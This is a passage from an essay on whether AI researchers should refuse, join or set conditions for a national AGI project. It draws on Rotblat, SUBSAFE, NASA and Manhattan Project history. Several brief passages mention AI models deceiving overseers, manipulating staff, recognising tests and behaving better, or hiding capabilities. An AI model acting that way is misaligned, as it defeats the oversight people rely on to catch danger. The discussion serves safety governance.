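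He also argues that if researchers publicly set a limit and then stay after their employer crosses it, officials and executives learn that the researchers will probably give way on the next one too. Dean did leave in August 2026, more than three months after the deal, but Turner says no public information connects his departure to it.

Critics object that a resignation may make news for a day but leave the safety team short a person for years. Leaders embarrassed by a public protest could also start to see all safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to those who remain. A few lesser-known names might add little, since the public has already heard grave warnings from more famous people, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Supporters of speaking out reply that even a dozen respected people at one company could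 make it normal for their colleagues to say the same.

A refusal informs outsiders only if they hear about it, learn why the person refused and have some reason to care who it was. Politely turning down a recruiter meets none of these conditions.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The best-known refusal in a secret weapons programme failed on this point. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, in January 1944 as part of the British team. In a 1989 conversation with the historian Martin Sherwin, published by the Nuclear Museum as *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he said fear of a German bomb was his only reason for doing the work. After months of doubt, he had persuaded himself that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one.

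That reason stopped convincing Rotblat during the year. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, describes a dinner in March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat was shocked. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told him that he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat could see how much effort the Americans needed to build the bomb, and he doubted that the Germans could do it faster.

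Rotblat told Sherwin that he made up his mind in October, when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, passed on intelligence that Germany was not working on a bomb. The date surprised Sherwin, because an Allied mission found direct evidence of this only later. So when Rotblat asked to leave, he may have known something that most of his colleagues did not.

Chadwick reported back that the laboratory's intelligence chief had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to return to Britain, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Agents had invented conversations and attached dates to them, which made the accusations easy to disprove. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed he would say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Rotblat sailed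 on Christmas Eve 1944, and a box with all his research notes and letters vanished on the train to New York.

His colleagues gave him various reasons for staying, in conversations before and after he left. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would leave the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists there were content to let others decide what to do with their work. Some of these reasons look like going along with the project without really deciding to, but others, such as the lives a quick end to the war might save, are ordinary moral arguments that he rejected.

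Rotblat's departure seems to have changed almost nothing about the bomb. Los Alamos tested it less than seven months after he sailed, and he does not claim that his absence caused any delay. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, an obituary in Science, calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. He could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so they had no example to follow. He explained his decision to the public about forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), which, according to its heading, tells the story "for the first time". He told Sherwin that for a long time he had not wanted to talk about it, and that he wrote the essay only after the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* pressed him.

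Leaving changed Rotblat's own life a good deal. He moved into medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons, first with a travelling exhibition called the Atom Train and later through the Pugwash Conferences, international meetings of scientists that grew out of his work with the philosopher Bertrand Russell. He and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. His departure probably gave him moral authority as a campaigner, especially after he could explain it. But Rotblat writes that he met Manhattan Project colleagues at Pugwash who shared his concern, so a scientist could stay to the end and still join the campaign afterwards.

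Leaving was easier for him than it would be for many insiders. He belonged to the British team, answered to Chadwick rather than the laboratory's director, and had a university post to return to. Even so, the intelligence chief had to release him.

### Refusals of military AI work

AI researchers who object to military work have mostly been able to say so in public. Their protests go back to 2018, when roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Several resigned, and Google gave up the contract. Later protests achieved less. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its workforce, asked the company to end its military contracts, and TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that Google had taken no decisive action. About 600 people, or about 0.3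 per cent of Google's employees, signed the April 2026 petition asking it to reject all classified work, but Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway. DeepMind staff in Britain then voted to form a union, as Fortune reported in May.

Some people have resigned, including Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI and left in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon deal. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Business Standard, *OpenAI's head of robotics resigns over company's deal with Pentagon*). She later said her main complaint was about governance, because OpenAI had rushed the announcement before defining the guardrails (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Senior Robotics Exec Resigns Over Pentagon Deal*). OpenAI replied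 that the agreement made its red lines clear.

Turner left Google DeepMind in June and turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified settings and that current models were "not robust enough" for military use, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Liguori resigned the same month, though her own work was peaceful and aimed to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she no longer believed the company's technology would do more good than harm and told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society was "a terrible idea". She objected to the general-purpose technology and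 not just to her own part in it, which is the broadest form of the contribution argument.

Google said it reviews its public-sector contracts consistently and protects staff who raise concerns. According to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, the contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Reports of the October resignations mention no change to these terms.

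There is better evidence that refusals worry the customer. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported, in a passage that Turner reproduces, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract. They were also uneasy that Google researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted for refusing similar terms. The officials feared that Google might back out again. A staff protest in 2018 could still make the Pentagon hesitate eight years later, but only until late April. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models regardless.

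Those who refused also gave different reasons. Biddle contrasts Liguori, who objected to what her employer was already doing, with a wave of researchers who had quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity. Turner comes closest to combining the two concerns. He left over weapons and surveillance, but he also warns that a model in a sealed military data centre may have no trained overseer reading its reasoning for signs of deception, which would give a misaligned system an easier start. A legislator who heard only the objection to killing would not learn about that danger.

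None of these people turned down a post in a state AGI project, and their employers could not stop them from talking as Los Alamos stopped Rotblat. A researcher who declines such a post before accepting a clearance can speak freely, but has not seen the system and can report only distrust of the project's aims or leaders. Someone who joins, finds a serious danger and then leaves has the evidence but may not be able to share it. Outsiders therefore learn most from a refusal at the outset when the researcher objects to the terms of the job, for example because nobody on the project has the authority to stop a dangerous test.

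## The case for joining only on conditions

A researcher who objects to the terms of a job can also try to change them. The argument for doing so is that a project's rules matter more than the intentions of the people it hires. Without rules, a careful researcher has to win an argument every time a test should wait, usually against people with higher rank and a deadline. If the rules require somebody to show that a test is safe before it runs, the delay doesn't depend on the researcher being brave, persuasive or well liked.

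Faced with Aschenbrenner's ambiguous alignment measurements, Shlegeris's ten employees would have to persuade their leaders to accept a three-month delay. But if the project needed a convincing safety case before it could begin its next training run, ambiguous measurements would be enough to hold it up, and the people who wanted to move quickly would have to do the persuading. On this view, a researcher should find out the rules before accepting the post, ask for better ones where they fall short, and decline if the project refuses.

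### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a set of such rules for a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but does not say how many people she interviewed, who they were or what she asked them. Readers therefore can't tell whether a recommendation reflects wide agreement or one person's suggestion, and have to judge it by the reasons and precedents she gives.

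Technical staff will usually be the first to see danger signs in a new model, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to report those signs to people with authority. Staff would report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set amount or a model showed a listed capability. The project would set the thresholds for reporting well below those for pausing, so that leaders had some warning. Reports would go to the board, named officials in the executive branch, the auditors and a team that estimates risk, so a manager who wanted to hide a bad result would have to keep it from all of them.

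For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system that US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Less urgent disagreements would go to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, as they do at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The dissenter could stay anonymous by sending a representative and could appeal the decision. Insiders who use these channels would be entitled to an answer, which most internal complaints procedures don't offer, and Hastings-Woodhouse would strengthen whistleblower law to cover them.

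Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once by contacting a designated colleague, the only other person needed to carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would avoid interacting with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the arrangement to the cable that anyone on a Toyota production line can pull to stop work. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse it, and mentions a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and would get a quick hearing while the training run continued.

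The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints: before and after the main phase of training, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case, and work would continue only if a supermajority accepted it. On a board of seven with a two-thirds rule, three sceptical members could hold up the project. An insider who had failed to convince the director could still try to convince the seven board members.

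Congress would give the board its power by law. The members would be civilians who understand catastrophic AI risks, with the same access to staff, information and data centres as contractors on the site. They would judge whether the work was technically safe and leave strategy and diplomacy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse takes much of this design from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees the country's nuclear weapons facilities. The Department of Energy must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them. Her board would be much more powerful, so the precedent is weak evidence that Congress would create it. Finding members would also be hard. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A president could fill the seats with distinguished people who do not understand what the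 insider is worried about.

Two other teams would check the project from within. Auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, would examine whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. At each checkpoint, a separate risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Its members would have no say in the response, which should make them less inclined to skew their estimate to fit a decision already made. An insider would get a second opinion from people who were not responsible for the schedule.

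The geopolitics unit would track rivals' progress, which would help technical staff, who often lose arguments about the threat from rivals because they cannot see the evidence. It would be separate from the developers, who might otherwise exaggerate the threat to justify working faster. An insider who hears that China is months from AGI would have to rely on intelligence gathered by others, as Rotblat did when he feared a German bomb. The unit would also prepare for crises, including an American pause, in which the United States would tell China that it had stopped, offer evidence of the danger if it could, and seek a treaty. With this plan ready, a director could pause without simply handing China the lead.

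A treaty would need some way to catch cheating, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a verification project in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It would work on monitoring data centres and on chips that block forbidden computations. Its staff would need less demanding clearances and could collaborate with other countries. For a researcher who fears speeding up the race, this may be the most attractive post in the scheme, because the work does not make the models more capable.

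The project would also limit how much research it gave to AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that if these systems made development 30 times faster, people might need at least 30 times as many hours to review the work. A team of ten reviewers would have to grow to 300. She wants a hard limit on the speed-up, board approval for any authority the systems receive, and a list of safety experiments ready for them to run. The limit would give the insiders enough time to notice if something went wrong.

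Much of the scheme depends on measurements that nobody can yet make well. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that there are no established methods for forecasting AI catastrophes, that companies' danger thresholds are often vague, and that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would often have to wait, and she accepts that this would delay AGI. A researcher who sets these terms is asking a project built for speed to agree in advance that it may have to slow down.

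### Turning a national project towards a halt

A pause would do more good if the project used the time to prevent a race from starting again. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest that a national project could switch from building superhuman AI to stopping anyone from building it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and think that building such systems soon would probably cause human extinction.

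If the project had absorbed the country's leading developers, fewer organisations would have to agree to a halt at home. The project would also have much of what an international halt requires, such as tight security around model weights, controls on chip exports and good intelligence about foreign data centres. Its engineers could switch to developing technology for monitoring computing worldwide. A halt would be the biggest change any insider could hope for, and evidence from the project's own models might help bring it about.

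But Barnett and Scher do not want the United States to start such a project. They expect it to fail at its own goals, and they see high risks of war, permanent authoritarian rule and loss of control of AI. The launch alone could draw China into an arms race or lead it to threaten sabotage. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, a rushed project might get it wrong. Finding and solving problems takes time, so racing, they write, "sets us up to solve only the easiest problems".

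They also present the change of purpose mainly as unanswered questions about how the project would recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous, who would have the authority to change it, and what would persuade its leaders to do so when they might have to give up power. By the time a change was needed, the project might employ thousands of people under a director chosen to move fast, all with good reasons to carry on. A researcher who joins in the hope of an eventual halt should therefore look for answers in the founding documents. These should name a body that can order a change and describe the findings that would oblige that body to consider one.

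The possibility of a later halt is a reason to join a project that already exists. But offering to join one that Congress is still debating, even on strict conditions, could help it win approval.

### How the Navy certifies submarines

At least one military organisation with a dangerous rival has accepted strict safety rules and kept them for decades. On 10 April 1963 USS Thresher, the first of a new class of fast nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians.

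The Navy never established the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave a House committee the Navy's best reconstruction. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints would have been faulty, and the Navy believes that at least one gave way. Seawater flooded the engine room and short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice then probably blocked the system that should have forced water out of the ballast tanks.

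The inspectors had found the warning, but they were working on terms that put the schedule first. After the sinking, the Navy changed its priorities. It immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, even though this was only about six months after the Cuban missile crisis. By June it had created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The programme is meant only to keep the sea out of the hull and enable the crew to recover if water gets in, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

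SUBSAFE divides authority among three offices. Programme managers are responsible for construction, maintenance, budget and schedule. A technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does the work, including shipyards, contractors and Navy headquarters. Before a submarine can begin sea trials, its programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the other two offices present. Any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved. After the trials, a second review decides whether the submarine can enter unrestricted service.

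Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes this as statements of fact about quality that are based on observations, measurements or tests and that someone else can verify. Typical examples are weld records and pressure-test results, signed by the person who did the work. Sullivan testified that a submarine cannot be certified without this evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". An AI project with the same rule could not rely on a famous researcher's assurance that a model was safe, so it would be harder for the project to use its safety staff to make itself look legitimate.

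The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes the programme would not have addressed. According to Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the programme's oversight committee, the Navy had not lost a certified submarine after fifty years.

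This comparison probably overstates SUBSAFE's effect. At the old rate the Navy would have lost about 17 submarines in those fifty years, but that rate includes decades of much cruder vessels, and better designs would have saved some crews anyway. The totals don't show how much each contributed. Still, the programme directly addressed the faults that probably sank Thresher, so it very likely deserves some of the credit.

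The rules also weakened over time. In the mid-1980s reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy had ordered a thorough evaluation in 1984, and it made the quality assurance office independent in September 1985, 22 years after the programme began. The office's audits then found discrepancies in the work. A researcher who joins an AI project with good written rules should still ask who checks that people follow them.

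NASA had similar rules on paper. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, compares the agency with SUBSAFE. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but they concluded that this "did not reflect reality". Many of its safety offices got their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. When engineers wanted images of the wing that foam had struck during launch, managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without telling them how. The engineers therefore had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe. Safety representatives attended the important meetings but only listened and agreed.

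After the Challenger disaster in 1986, a presidential commission called for NASA to set up an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office that summer but did not give its head that authority, and much of the agency's safety work still relied on other programmes for funding. An insider who had asked only for "an independent safety office" would have got one without the authority the commission called for.

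The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that the Navy granted few exceptions to its requirements, and that a programme manager who wanted one needed approval from both the technical authority and the office that verifies compliance. NASA waived its requirements more easily. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, according to Warwick, a FlightGlobal journalist.

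The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that verifies whether Air Force rockets are ready to launch and faces no pressure over cost or schedule. The board put the probability of failure for these rockets at 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. It attributed much of the difference to independent verification, though military and commercial launches probably differ in other ways.

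### What does not carry over from submarines

The Navy accepted SUBSAFE only after 129 people had died. It had no true guide to submarine safety before then, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships. The Navy was also able to study the disaster through a court of inquiry, which produced 166 findings of fact and 19 recommendations. It changed the new requirements 37 times over the next 11 years before collecting them in a manual. If a misaligned AGI escaped control, there might be nobody able to hold an inquiry. So an AGI project would need its rules before its first disaster, when its leaders have the least reason to accept them.

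Smaller accidents, such as the July breach of Hugging Face, could make leaders more willing to adopt safety rules. Insiders who have a draft rule ready when the next accident happens may get it adopted in weeks, after years of failing to interest anyone in it.

Engineers also understood the physics of submarines. They knew the pressure at each depth, and inspecting a pipe joint does not change how well it holds. A test of 145 joints therefore told them a good deal about the other 2,855. An AI model, by contrast, may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or deliberately hide what it can do, and a new version may fail in ways the old one did not. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* says that SUBSAFE works mainly with fixed requirements and uses probability estimates selectively, for new, poorly understood risks. In an AGI project, almost every serious risk would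 be of this kind.

But an inspector could check some parts of an AGI project almost the way the Navy checks a weld. Staff can test whether the shutdown procedure works, whether the logs are complete and whether anyone can copy the weights out of the building, and each test produces a record. An AI version of SUBSAFE could start with these tests, as the Navy started with watertight hulls, and leave the much harder question of a model's aims to the safety case.

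A project that copied the Navy's organisation chart would still need a safety culture like the Navy's. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as something engineers can install, like an operating system, a mistake that the sociologist Susan Silbey identified in 2009. Culture affects whether a junior operator can overrule a senior one without being seen as overstepping. The Navy works on its culture every year through mandatory training, in which staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened. Many of the designers and senior managers also go to sea on each submarine's trials, so their own safety depends on the welds.

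Under SUBSAFE, the Navy decides whether a particular submarine is fit to dive. The program has no authority over how many submarines the Navy builds or how the country deals with its rivals. It is therefore a good precedent for blocking a dangerous step from inside a project, but a weak one for changing the project's pace or aim.

### Would a project built for speed agree?

Critics of this position expect a project built for speed to refuse the conditions, or to accept them and then waive them as soon as they get in the way.

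If the project refuses a researcher's conditions, the researcher at least learns which safeguards it won't accept before taking a clearance. But one person has little bargaining power, as Turner found at Google. A dozen specialists asking together for the same terms would have a better chance, though they might still fail if the government were willing to hire less demanding people.

Some of the conditions would delay the project less than leaders might fear. If each person on a core team of 300 raised one false alarm a year, and each alarm stopped training for an hour, the project would lose 300 hours, or twelve and a half days, plus restart time. That is about a seventh of a three-month delay, and a real team would probably raise far fewer alarms. Leaders who care only about speed could accept short halts. They would fight harder against a board that could keep the work stopped for months,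 but that authority is what would settle Aschenbrenner's dilemma.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single national project could keep its promises more easily than companies can. She cites Anthropic's safety policy, which let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A national project could not use a domestic competitor as an excuse. But she admits that fear of being overtaken by a foreign rival could tempt it to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive.

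Later waivers are the more serious problem. The Pentagon can waive its own rules, and a director can usually set aside a policy he or she wrote. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy allows exceptions, but the person responsible for the schedule cannot approve them alone, and whoever approves them must identify the risks and answer for the decision. The same rule in an AGI project would make waivers slower and leave a record for the auditors. A law would be stronger than a policy because only Congress can repeal it, but a president could still leave seats on the board empty or fill them with allies.

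Conditions also weaken over time. The Navy's standards had slipped after about twenty years of success, and standards could slip much sooner in a project that trains several models a year and believes it is losing a race. But a researcher worried about drifting along with their colleagues would still benefit considerably from written conditions, because a broken rule is easier to recognise than a gradual change in attitudes.

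Good terms can also create false confidence. Impressive rules will reassure legislators whether or not anybody follows them, and managers can be wrong about their own agency, as NASA's were when they sincerely believed it had a strong safety culture. A researcher who negotiates excellent conditions but never checks whether they are met could make the project look more legitimate than a researcher who had asked for nothing.

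### What to get in writing

A researcher can check some conditions from public laws, budgets and the employment contract. Others will depend on classified records, so the offer should let the researcher inspect those records after receiving a clearance and withdraw before starting work. An outside assessment of the project's safety culture is also worth requesting. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes such assessments for AI developers and points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already does them for nuclear facilities.

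A researcher who can get only some of the conditions below should insist on the authority to stop work and on outside approval of waivers, because managers who can grant their own waivers can undo all the other conditions.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The researcher can halt a training run or test for a short fixed period without a manager's approval. | Ask who last used this power, how long the halt lasted and what happened to that person afterwards. If nobody has used it, ask for a drill. |
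| Work stops at set checkpoints until an independent board accepts a safety case. | Read the law or order that gives the board its power. Find out who appoints the members, and ask for an example of a case they rejected. |
| Only someone outside the programme's management can approve a waiver, in writing. | Ask how many waivers managers requested in the past year, how many they got and who signed them. |
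| The programme's managers do not control the safety team's budget, pay or promotions. | Trace the money to its source, and ask who writes the team's performance reviews. |
| Reports of danger reach the board, the auditors and named officials as soon as they reach the director. | Send a test report and ask each recipient when it arrived. |
| The researcher can examine every system they are supposed to assess, and can brief the inspector general and cleared legislators without the director present. | Compare the researcher's list of systems with the auditors' list. Ask the legislators' staff when they last had such a briefing. |
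| The project has a plan for a long pause and for seeking a joint halt with the rival, and the plan names who decides. | Ask to read it, and ask when the officials named in it last rehearsed it. |

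## What scientists and safety engineers changed in the nuclear weapons programme

The American nuclear weapons programme was about as secret and hurried as an AI project built for speed is likely to be, and many of its early records are now open. Its leaders feared a rival, first Germany and later the Soviet Union. Many people who worked on it worried about what they were making. Joseph Rotblat left in 1944, but most of the others stayed, and some tried to change what the programme did.

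The success of scientists and safety engineers depended a great deal on whether they asked to fix a technical hazard, set a design standard, or change the programme's aim. A technical hazard is a particular way the work can go wrong, such as a tank that holds too much uranium, and an insider who finds one asks for a calculation or a repair. A design standard is a rule that every weapon must meet, including weapons with no known fault. The programme's aim covers which weapons the country builds, how soon, and how it uses them.

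### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer was concerned enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, also in the Berkeley group, soon concluded that such a reaction could not happen, and the work continued.

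Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the question more thoroughly at Los Alamos. Bethe said in a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on Physics Forums, that this work "put the question really at rest". Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret 1946 report, LA-602. By then the United States had exploded three bombs, so the leaders who approved the first test relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

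LA-602 compares the energy hot air gains when its nitrogen nuclei fuse with the energy it loses when its electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Wherever the physicists were unsure of a number, they chose one that made the reaction more likely to spread. For example, they assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most they thought possible, and that nitrogen nuclei reacted very readily when they collided.

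The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Just above 10 MeV (a temperature expressed as an energy), the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The reaction needed a hot sphere about 57 metres in radius, because its energy would leak out of a smaller one. Heating that much air would take about 1.5 million kilograms of fission fuel, even if all of it fissioned and all the energy went into the air. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, most of which never fissioned. In a very large fireball, the electrons would also lose energy through collisions with light. The report concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

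That caution was justified. In March 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, mainly because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. The yield was 2.5 times their prediction, an error larger than the smallest safety margin in LA-602. The atmospheric calculation was more reliable than this comparison suggests, because Konopinski and his colleagues had overstated the danger at several steps, while the Bravo team was aiming for a best estimate.

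Compton apparently had a limit in mind. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. The novelist Pearl S. Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. In her account, this number is the highest risk he would accept, though people often repeat it as the result of the calculation. Even that is doubtful, because her account is a magazine article written 17 years later. LA-602 gives no probability, and Bethe always maintained that the reaction was impossible.

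If Compton did set this limit, it was strict for someone racing Hitler to build the bomb, though perhaps not strict enough. About 2.3 billion people were alive, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, not counting anyone born later. The calculations were reassuring, so nobody found out whether he would have stopped.

The warning was nevertheless easy for the leaders to take seriously, because they would have died with everybody else if it had been right, and checking it took only some physicists' time.

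### Feynman at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, from the much more common uranium-238. Most of the staff did not know what the material was for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave about thirty years after the war, Feynman describes how their ignorance nearly caused a disaster.

The chemists at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, even after Los Alamos had sent them instructions. Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, said he would have to go and watch. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information at Los Alamos. Segrè insisted that they would never get the measurements right otherwise, and the Army gave in. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked whether they would handle the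 purified material the same way, and whether it might explode. Nobody had thought of that, and Army officers complained that Segrè's visit had upset everyone.

The Army had considered the danger but got the physics wrong. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms by Feynman's recollection, and that the plant would never have that much purified material in one place. But water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily than fast ones, so a chain reaction can start with much less uranium when it is dissolved in water. Feynman said a hundred times less, which is about right, since less than a kilogram can be enough. The burst of radiation from such a reaction could have killed people nearby, though the reaction would not have flattened the town as a bomb would.

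Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where uranium would collect. Two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely come together, Robert Christy's for solutions and Feynman's for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to deliver the results, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went instead. Feynman found that the danger was greater than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but missed another on the other side of the same wall, and neutrons can pass through walls.

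Before Feynman left for Oak Ridge, Oppenheimer named the technically capable people there who had to attend the meeting and understand the problem. If they were absent, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety. They attended, but a colonel sent word that Feynman should give them the safety rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that people could not follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they understood these. The colonel asked for five minutes, went to the window to think, and agreed to let him explain.

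Feynman was in his twenties and had no power to stop anything at Oak Ridge. Oppenheimer's sentence worked because it made the colonel responsible for what happened next. If the colonel refused and the plant had an accident, everyone would know he had overruled Los Alamos. He could also lose the uranium the whole project was waiting for, whereas agreeing required only one exception to a secrecy rule.

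The immediate fixes were fairly simple. Staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart. Oak Ridge also set up small groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers redesigned the plant that would handle the purified uranium to prevent any single stuck valve from letting a dangerous amount build up. A few months later they asked Feynman to check the blueprints. He did not know what one of the symbols meant and was too embarrassed to ask, so he pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and realised that he had, by luck, found a flaw in a design they believed already allowed for such faults.

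Feynman was a practised storyteller, so the dialogue is not a reliable transcript. But the hazard was real, and the good advice given in 1945 did not protect the site permanently. In June 1958, uranium solution at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant drained into a drum where workers expected only water, and the resulting chain reaction exposed eight of them to radiation.

Feynman describes another occasion when security officers relaxed a rule. The Army had assigned clever young soldiers to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant, and they completed three problems in nine months. Feynman wanted to explain the work to them, and Oppenheimer got permission. They then completed nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate. The soldiers weren't in danger, so faster work was apparently reason enough to relax the rule.

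### Arguing about how to use the bomb

Many scientists had joined the project because they feared a German bomb. That reason no longer applied after Germany surrendered in May 1945, but Los Alamos was working harder than ever to finish. According to CERN Courier, Feynman told the BBC late in life that he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. The Chicago laboratory had largely solved its main problems by the time Germany surrendered, so its staff had more time to argue about what should happen next.

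Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and President Truman had the authority to make the decisions the scientists hoped to influence. Stimson chaired the Interim Committee, which concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When Compton brought this news to Chicago, James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, formed a committee of seven to examine the question. They finished their report on 11 June, ten days after the Interim Committee reached the conclusion they wanted to change.

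In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, and they argued largely from American security. The scientific basis of the bomb was no secret, they wrote, so other countries would soon have one, and America's crowded cities made it especially vulnerable. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and the United States would struggle to win other countries' trust after a surprise attack with such a weapon. If an agreement was hopeless, they argued, the United States should hide the fact that the bomb worked for as long as possible and use the time to extend its lead, because the race would start in earnest once the world knew.

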